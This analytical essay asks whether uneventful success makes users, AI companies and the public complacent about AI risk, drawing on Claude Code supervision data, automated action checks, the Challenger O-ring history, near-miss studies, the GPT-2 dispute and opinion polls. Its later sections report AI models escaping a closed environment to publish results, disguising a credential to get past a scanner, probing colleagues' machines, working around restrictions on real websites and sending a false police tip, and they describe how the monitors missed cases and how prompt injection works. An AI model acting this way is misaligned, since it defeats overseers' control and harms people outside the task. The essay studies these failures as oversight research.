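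### Less approving and more interrupting

Data from real use allow a more charitable reading. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) If experienced users were only complacent, they should have interrupted less. Anthropic concludes that they have changed how they supervise the agent and have not necessarily stopped supervising it. They let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

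That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without any increase in vigilance. A user who approves each step can object by refusing one. Once she turns on automatic approval, she can object only by interrupting, so some refusals should reappear as interruptions. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product asked for approval by default, so some of the shift may just be people changing a setting to suit themselves.

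People also interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than stopping something harmful. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who had enough help to carry on alone. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic didn't measure how often people should have stepped in.

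Anthropic's own staff were probably justified in relaxing their oversight somewhat. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The pattern is harder to defend among Anthropic's business customers and other developers who build on its models. People were involved in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic thinks this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

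*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that many carefully review the code an agent writes but not the actions it takes. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Focusing on the code may be a good use of time when the main risk is a bug, since the bug will be in the finished code. It works badly for an action such as deleting data, which may leave no trace in the code.

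Part of the change is therefore better-placed attention, and another part is probably complacency. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. If experience mainly taught people where the danger lies, these developers should have been more careful about approvals. They may have used agents more and so heard of more incidents, but knowing about the danger evidently wasn't enough to keep them checking.

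### Handing the checks to a machine

If people approve nearly everything, an automated check could do the routine approving. Anthropic made automated checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Another AI model reviews each action that could do real damage and blocks the ones that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user.

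The check blocked 937 of the commands that the 1,053 testers saw, or 89%, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. Adding a distracted human reviewer behind the check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89% to just under 90%.

Real sessions provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

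Anthropic's earlier account of the system, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the check had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. That is fair, but such people seem to be rare. In the studies of AI agents described above, no group's catch rate for silent defects, dangerous commands or out-of-bounds actions came close to the check's 83%, although the tasks differed a good deal.

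Outside opinion is mixed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested an earlier version of the check on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and it missed far more than in Anthropic's own tests. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post about the August figures, accepted that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed to the 11% it misses and asked for more independent confirmation.

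Supervising the check is still partly the user's job, because Claude Code goes back to asking her to approve actions after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. She then has to judge a difficult case with little recent practice. Yan's experiment included a version of this arrangement, in which a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to a person. Seven of those ten were out of bounds, and people still approved those seven 46% of the time.

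Most of the supervision moves to the company, which is in some ways better placed to do it. Anthropic can test the check on thousands of known dangerous commands at any time and see which ones it misses. It also sees what the check stops. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A company that studies such near misses is regularly reminded of the risks, unlike a user clicking through harmless prompts.

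But a flaw in a shared check lets the same kind of action through for every user, and fewer people are watching. When thousands of users click through prompts, their lapses are scattered, and an alert user will sometimes catch what others miss. The company's staff can also become complacent, especially if the check keeps passing its tests and customers like it.

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This focuses human review where a mistake would do the most harm. It also relies on users to recognise high-stakes changes and review them closely, after they have learned from the default setting that they usually don't need to.

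## How organisations relax after uneventful success

Moving routine checks from users to the company helps only if the company stays careful. Organisations have defences that a tired programmer lacks, such as written standards, review meetings and specialists whose job is to object, but they can keep all of these and still grow careless. One way this happens is that an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards because nothing has gone wrong, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

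### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

Vaughan developed the idea to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's rocket boosters. Each joint was sealed by a primary rubber O-ring and a backup. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas never to touch the rings.

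It touched them on many flights. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a sequence of five steps that NASA repeated as the damage recurred:

1. Engineers inspect a recovered booster and find damage they did not expect.
2. NASA officially acknowledges a possible danger.
3. Engineers analyse the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back safely.

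The successful flight made the accepted damage a precedent. Engineers then compared new damage with what they had last accepted instead of with the original design, so each increase looked small. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident gives the measurements.

| Flight | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
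| February 1984 | Damage to two primary rings | Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | One primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, though the backup held | NASA imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it before every later flight |

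The shuttle's design allowed for no O-ring erosion, but NASA had officially accepted some, with a safety margin of about 5%. Erosion on the April 1985 flight then exceeded the calculated maximum by 90%, because the calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal. Six shuttle flights returned safely under waivers before Challenger was lost on the seventh.

The damage was hard to interpret as it happened. After a repair, several flights might return with undamaged rings, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some damage seemed to have a cause that would not recur, such as unusually cold weather. Later, damage became so common that engineers saw it as normal for the machine.

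NASA's managers also misread their uneventful flights. The night before Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F, they compared the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. They left out the flights without damage. When the Commission included those flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or colder.

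The shuttle's overall record was also less reassuring than it must have felt. The shuttle had launched 24 times without a disaster, which, by the rule of three, is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per launch.

### Mistake or gamble?

The Commission blamed managers who had broken rules to keep to the schedule. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan started from a similar view, because she was looking for an example of misconduct. After working through a huge archive of NASA documents, she concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". NASA's rules allowed the waivers, for example, and required an extra review and a signature for each one. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had also helped write the earlier assessments that found the shuttle safe to fly.

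Only Vaughan's version is a case of complacency. If the managers knew how dangerous the rings were and flew anyway, they were reckless.

Some of the documents don't fit Vaughan's account very well. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote to his management of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe", which he also used in the memo, was an official NASA category covering more than 700 shuttle parts, so the word alarmed nobody. This may explain how managers read the memo, but Boisjoly's fear doesn't sound routine. By the end of that year his colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the problem with the O-rings. A few engineers who worked closely with the rings seem to have stayed worried, or become more worried, while the organisation around them relaxed.

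Engineers raised their worries at the lowest level of NASA's pre-launch review, where they argued all day over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the same material filled two pages and took ten minutes to cover. Everyone knew about the damage, but the people at the top saw a condensed assessment that left out the contradictory evidence.

Vaughan thinks a run of good luck is only part of the explanation. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget, and the agency needed frequent launches to justify its funding. One manager told her that he spent far more time on the booster parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster at sea, whereas a damaged O-ring cost very little.

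NASA made the same mistake again with the shuttle Columbia, which broke apart on its return to Earth in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had been coming off for years, and engineers had come to treat it as routine. In *System Effects*, Vaughan notes that NASA had made many changes after the Challenger accident, including better tracking of faults, but that some had not lasted through the 17 years between the accidents. She mentions forgetting as the usual explanation, but says nobody can tell how much it mattered at NASA, because later budget decisions also weakened the reforms.

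### Near misses that feel like successes

A damaged seal that still holds is a near miss. The damage shows that something is wrong, but people seem to give more weight to the good outcome.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that escaped failure partly by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. An organisation that judges its managers this way will promote some of them for being lucky.

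In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. Participants felt safer after a near miss, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the riskier choices were not mainly due to people reasoning that a system which survives trouble must be sturdy.

This finding makes complacency harder to detect in an AI company, which might publish the same estimate of catastrophic risk every year while its staff feel safer and take bigger chances. Anthropic's stated estimate did not fall between 2025 and 2026, but this is only weak evidence that its staff stayed equally careful.

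Near misses also affect people's decisions about protecting their own homes. ASIS's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011) describes an experiment where about 100 people, many of them business students, imagined buying a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to insure it against flooding. One group heard nothing about past near misses, another heard of one the year before, and a third heard of near misses over several years. The researchers concluded that people mistake good fortune for resilience.

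How much should a near miss change someone's mind about whether a rocket's design is safe? Suppose, using invented numbers, that the design has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous design has a near miss on one flight in five and a disaster on one in fifty. A sound design has a near miss on one flight in a hundred and never has a disaster. The next flight has a near miss.

- An engineer who counts it as a near miss should now think the design is 69% likely to be dangerous, because near misses are 20 times more common with a dangerous design.
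- A manager who hears only that the rocket came back should lower his estimate slightly, from 10% to 9.8%.

Both have reasoned correctly about the same flight. The manager has gone wrong only because someone recorded the near miss as a success.

The wording used to record a near miss can also change what people do. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

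These studies mostly asked individuals, working alone, to make decisions about hypothetical missions and houses. But the NASA staff in the first study worked for an agency that had lost two shuttles after misreading this kind of evidence, and they still saw the near miss as a success.

### How the same steps could work with AI

Suppose a company tests a new AI model and finds that it lies to the tester in 2% of runs. Staff report this, study the lies, and find them trivial. The company releases the model, and nobody gets hurt. The next model lies in 3% of runs. Staff now compare 3% with 2% rather than with the zero they once expected, and the increase looks small.

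Drift of this kind would be harder to see at an AI company than at NASA. NASA's engineers could measure O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch and compare it with the amount expected from the design. AI developers often replace their tests when new models outgrow them, so a result of 3% this year may not be comparable to 3% last year. This also makes it harder for an outsider to prove that a company's standards have slipped.

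### The argument over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company worried that people would misuse it, for example to mass-produce misleading text, so it withheld the full model. It released a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model in November. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. When OpenAI released the full model, it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

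OpenAI looked back on this decision six years later in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The post says that OpenAI used to expect one sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. On that view, developers can prepare for the leap only by practising, which means treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and the company says it took this approach to GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress and favours iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and learning about safety from their use.

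Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had taken part in the GPT-2 decision, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said the release of GPT-2 was itself iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He also said that nobody involved had based the decision on a sudden leap to AGI, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He was most worried by the burden of proof he saw in the post, under which people who raise concerns are alarmists until they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the rule is "otherwise, just keep shipping".

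Brundage is right that a harmless outcome doesn't show that the caution was a mistake. In early 2019 nobody had released a model like this, and the downsides of a staged release were some months of delay and some ridicule for OpenAI. Like buying insurance, a decision can be sensible on the evidence available even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

But GPT-2 is a poor example of the preparedness paradox. OpenAI first withheld the full model as a safeguard but later released it, and much stronger models have since become freely available. If GPT-2 had been very dangerous, the harm should have appeared once anyone could download it. The hazard from GPT-2 was small, as some critics had said beforehand. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that a model of this strength needs less caution.

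The post says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It doesn't quite conclude that warnings about AI are usually exaggerated, which would have been unreasonable. Brundage objected to the post's tone and to its account of the past, which makes caution look like the product of a discarded theory. If new staff learn that account, the next person who wants to delay a release will find it harder to do so.

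Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, raised a more practical problem with Nolan. Learning from each release works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. A system very different from the last one can behave in ways that the earlier record gave no reason to expect.

### Security that nobody has broken yet

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies in December 2025. He was concerned with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. The system may follow them as if they came from its user. For example, an assistant that can read its owner's email and send messages might forward private documents to a stranger.

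*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger, who argues that companies let AI systems take important actions based on text an attacker could have written, although nobody can guarantee that the systems will follow their real instructions. This usually goes well, so companies become less careful or drop human oversight. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison had similarly been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection if no attack had done headline-making damage.

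Rehberger's argument is stronger for deliberate attacks than for accidents. Every shuttle flight put the O-rings under pressure, so every safe return was some evidence about them. A year without incidents for an AI assistant may only mean that criminals had easier targets. An attacker can also wait until the assistant has access to something worth stealing.

Companies' use of AI assistants is less clearly a case of normalization of deviance. NASA had a written expectation of no O-ring erosion, and Vaughan could trace how that expectation changed. Many companies that adopted AI assistants never had a standard for how much untrusted text an assistant may act on, so they had nothing to depart from. Some may also have understood the risk and decided that the assistant was worth it. Showing that they drifted would require an early rule, such as "a person approves every outgoing message", and a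 record of the company loosening it after months without an attack.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

There is a good deal of evidence that developers have loosened their safeguards. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The same month, it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully.

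In February 2026, Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reported that Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

Organisations let some commitments lapse without announcing it. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. According to Nolan, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it never got that share. OpenAI dissolved the team that year after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

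By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns…* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson was in a good position to know, but people who leave in protest are not a random sample of the staff, and "broken" could refer to many problems besides complacency.

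The same companies have also stopped work because of safety problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the best-documented case. OpenAI had built a model that could work on a hard problem alone for very long periods, and it let some staff use the model under monitoring. The model often kept trying when it hit a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one case, it was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment and then published them on a public website. In another, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it disguised the credential to get past it.

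OpenAI paused the model, built new tests from these failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each step could seem harmless by itself. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI then gave staff limited access again.

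In September OpenAI went further and cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

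Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. It explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…*, 2026). The police were angry that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

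### How much the pauses prove

These decisions had drawbacks for the companies, and a thoroughly complacent developer would not have made them. OpenAI, for example, gave up a release date in a very competitive market.

But all of the pauses followed visible trouble. Under the complacency argument, people should become careful again after a scare, as parents did after measles outbreaks, so the pauses are compatible with it. A developer that kept up or strengthened its safeguards through a long quiet period would be better evidence against it. The GPT-6.1 case comes closest, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had used the model. A company that still runs the test and lets the result stop a launch has kept the most important part of the process.

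Vaughan points out that NASA always halted flights to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But it came to accept ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. An AI company could likewise pause after a dramatic escape by a model and still get used to minor misbehaviour.

OpenAI's account may contain an example. The company says that everything its new safeguards missed in the replays was low severity. In one incident, the model explored other machines on the network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI may well be right that neither could have done much damage. Still, only the timeout kept the second from causing harm, and the first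 is the kind of behaviour that led to the pause. Whether this is normalization depends on how the company responds when the next model does the same thing slightly more often.

The next few months of such a system are probably the most revealing. OpenAI says it made its first safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt less, without weakening them. It also says it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since staff regained access to the model. Reducing false alarms is sensible, since people ignore a monitor that interrupts constantly. But several weeks without serious circumvention are weak evidence about rare failures, and a team that loosens its monitor slightly after each quiet period would be following NASA's five steps.

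The companies' record in 2026 has been eventful. Their own staff have seen models break out of closed environments, disguise what they were doing and meddle with other people's websites. Developers are therefore unlikely to forget the danger as a parent who has never seen measles might. The greater risk is that they see so many near misses that each one seems ordinary. There is also reason to think they don't see every near miss, since METR's October review judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

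### Competition, cost and reasonable learning

A company can loosen a safeguard without having become complacent. Competition, cost or a correct judgement that the safeguard wasn't needed could also explain the change, and these explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When the company loosens a safeguard | What its staff believe about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | After a quiet period, even with no rival close behind | It has fallen further than the evidence justifies |
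| Competition | When a rival is about to release | It may be as high as ever |
| Cost | When the safeguard gets more expensive or money gets tighter | It may be as high as ever |
| Reasonable learning | After tests show that the safeguard adds little or that something else works as well | It has fallen in line with the evidence |

Competition explains the weakened commitments best. OpenAI's revised framework mentions rivals, and Kaplan gave competition as Anthropic's reason. These statements aren't conclusive, because a company might blame its competitors rather than admit that it no longer takes a danger seriously. But a complacent company would have little reason to promise, as OpenAI did, that it would announce any adjustment and check its effect on overall risk.

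The shorter tests are harder to classify. The Financial Times linked them to competition, while OpenAI in effect defended them as reasonable learning, since automated tests may find in a day what used to take people weeks. OpenAI could check this by running the old, slow tests on a few models after the fast ones and counting what the fast ones missed. If the slow tests found nothing new, the company was right to drop them, but if it never checked, it was relying on earlier releases having gone well.

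Cost is probably the main reason the long-term safety team didn't get its computing power. Computing power is scarce, and a product team can show what it would earn with more of it. The case resembles that of the NASA manager who worried about parachutes. Complacency may still have played some part, because leaders who expected disaster soon would presumably have found the computing power somewhere.

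Anthropic's decision to replace most permission prompts in Claude Code looks more like reasonable learning than any of these cases does, because the company tested people against the automated check and published the results. It also had a commercial motive for the change.

The GPT-2 dispute is the best candidate for complacency, although it concerns how OpenAI described its past caution, not a change in testing. Neither competition nor budget pressure forced OpenAI to call that caution outsized. The company changed its view of its old worries after seeing several generations of models released without catastrophe, and that change was partly justified. Whether OpenAI went too far depends on whether it now demands stronger evidence of danger before delaying a release, as Brundage feared. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that, at least in September 2026, a bad test result was enough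 evidence to stop a release.

The causes also reinforce one another. A company under pressure from a rival has a motive to believe that a test is unnecessary, and a year without harm makes that easier to believe. At NASA, schedule pressure gave people a reason to accept the damaged rings, and each safe return made the decision look sound. One can ask whether an organisation would have kept a safeguard without the pressure, or without the run of safe results, but it may not make sense to ask which of the two was responsible.

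To tell whether competition or complacency led a developer to cut tests, an investigator could compare the dates on which it shortened or dropped each test with its rivals' release dates. Competition is the more likely cause if most cuts came in the weeks before a rival's launch, while complacency is more likely if they accumulated steadily through quiet periods, including when the developer was comfortably ahead. Risk estimates that staff wrote down before each decision would also help, because people remember their old worries as smaller once nothing has happened.

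Near misses allow a more direct test. An investigator could remove the outcomes from a developer's incident reports and ask experienced outsiders to grade how serious each incident was. If the developer's own grades are consistently milder, and grow milder from year to year for the same behaviour, its standards are becoming more lenient. Competition and cost would affect how the company responds to an incident, but they give staff less reason to grade it as minor.

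Very little of this material is public. Outside assessors now work inside some AI companies, but the companies can still redact parts of what the assessors publish. Vaughan could trace NASA's decisions launch by launch because she had more than 122,000 pages of the agency's documents. A presidential commission had collected the records on the boosters, and it had the power to demand them only because a shuttle had already been lost.

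## Whether public concern about AI has faded

Outsiders can rarely see how an AI company's standards change, but they can follow public opinion because pollsters have repeated some questions for years. If time without a catastrophe makes people complacent, public concern should have declined since 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and hundreds of experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On some questions, concern did decline for a year or two, but by 2026 it had returned to its starting level, although no catastrophe had happened.

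### Three repeated questions

Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI are snapshots and that comparable figures over many years are rare. Three American series are long enough to be useful. YouGov (2026) asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and the table counts those who are very or somewhat concerned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on whether people think AI does more harm than good. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

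| Year | AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More harm than good (Gallup) | More concerned than excited (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 37% |
| 2022 | – | – | 38% |
| 2023 | 46% in April, 43% in November | 40% | 52% |
| 2024 | 36% in December | – | 51% |
| 2025 | 37% in March, 43% in June | 31% | 50% |
| 2026 | 45% in April | 39% | 52% |

The YouGov and Gallup series dipped and then returned almost exactly to their first readings. The Pew series jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has stayed level since. The complacency argument predicts the dips, but the recoveries are harder to reconcile with it. So is the Pew series, which should have fallen after three quiet years if the argument held.

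The jump in the Pew series doesn't fit well either, because AI had done little visible harm by the summer of 2023. But by then millions of people had tried a chatbot, and prominent researchers had begun to warn publicly about the technology. Similarly, Americans learned to fear measles from doctors and officials while the disease was disappearing.

### Which changes are real?

YouGov surveys about 1,100 people in each poll, with a margin of error of about four points. The margin for the difference between two polls is larger, about √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, because either poll can be off. The fall from 46% to 36% and the rise from 36% to 45% are both well outside that margin. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 barely exceeds it, and the one-point gap between April 2023 and April 2026 is too small to show a change in opinion.

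Bentley-Gallup's samples were larger, with 5,458 adults in 2023 and 3,270 in 2026, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for swings of eight or nine points. Pew's margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so the movements between 50% and 52% are probably noise.

Pollsters also change their questions and samples. In 2021 Pew introduced its question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the first result isn't strictly comparable with the rest. But the jump came later, between two surveys with the same wording. YouGov ran its extinction question twice in April 2023. The first time, it followed a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks", and YouGov worried that this might have alarmed people. The second time, YouGov dropped the earlier question and sampled adult citizens instead of all adults. The result was almost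 identical, which suggests that such small changes don't matter much.

A more serious worry is that YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, which anybody can join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left such polls out of his comparison of five AI surveys. He mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% with a randomly recruited panel. If an opt-in panel has the same bias every year, its percentages will be wrong, but the trend may still be right. It's therefore safer to use the YouGov series as evidence that concern fell and rose than as evidence that 45% of Americans fear extinction.

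People also answer these questions imprecisely. In a separate survey, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the figure for AI, but it is four points below the April 2026 result. The gap is within the margin of error, and the public mood may have differed between the surveys. Still, it is a reason for caution about any argument based on a four-point change.

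### Who became more worried, and who less

In Pew's surveys, the overall share of U.S. adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed level because large changes in two age groups offset each other. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell every year, from 59% to 47% (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

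Concern has faded steadily in one age group, though the national figures don't show it. This may not be complacency. The share of that group expecting AI to lead to job losses rose slightly, from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, so its members have not simply stopped seeing problems. Some may have found the technology useful.

Gallup's figures show a similar split. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025, while the national share fell nine points. The national decline must have come entirely from people 30 or older. In 2026 the share of under-30s with this view reached 47%.

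Political differences have grown too. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Roser puts the figures a year later at 49% and 56%. The divide has grown much more over whether AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

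What AI has or hasn't done doesn't easily explain the difference between liberals and conservatives, who have lived through the same years without a catastrophe and read about many of the same incidents. Party leaders may explain it, since President Trump treats AI as an economic priority and has dismissed warnings about extinction. But conservatives were about as concerned in 2026 as in 2023, so if he has influenced them, he has kept their concern from rising but hasn't reduced it.

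### Losing a job and losing the species

Someone who tells a pollster that she worries about AI may be thinking of her salary, her children's homework or human extinction, and these worries don't rise and fall together.

According to YouGov (2025), the share of American workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. In April 2026 it was 36%. Over the same period, concern about extinction fell by ten percentage points and then recovered. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction was recovering, and rose to 41% by April 2026.

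People have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in the country as a whole. In Pew's surveys, the share who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup found that 79% expected job losses within ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

Far more people are also very concerned about everyday harms than about extinction. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 57% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 45% about the replacement of human jobs, but only 18% about the end of the human race. Only the YouGov series is of much use for judging whether the public still fears the kind of catastrophe that safety researchers worry about, because people answering the Gallup and Pew questions could count any of these harms.

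Even the YouGov question is ambiguous. A person who is "concerned about the possibility" of extinction may think it likely, or may only mean that it would be terrible. Measles surveys measure perceived likelihood and severity separately, and the two moved in opposite directions.

### 73% in September 2026

The highest figure for fear of AI is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The poll asked a different question from the YouGov series, so the two sources don't show a rise from 45% to 73%.

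Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially threaten* survival, while YouGov asks whether it *will cause* the end of humanity, and a cautious person can easily agree with the first but not the second. Quinnipiac's telephone poll also had fewer people without an answer, about 2%, compared with 18% who were unsure in YouGov's online survey. Excluding these people raises YouGov's figure to about 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%, so this difference explains less than a third of the gap.

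Results vary with the question asked. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults conducted on 13–15 September. Asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, for a total of 63%, which headlines rounded to two thirds. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, appears to count "moderate" answers as fear, which is debatable.

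People may also have been thinking of human misuse of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

### What drove the dip?

Gallup's 2024 survey, described in *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, found that fewer people saw AI as harmful than before. Concern in YouGov's polls was lowest in December 2024 and March 2025. People therefore became calmer about AI between mid-2023 and the end of 2024.

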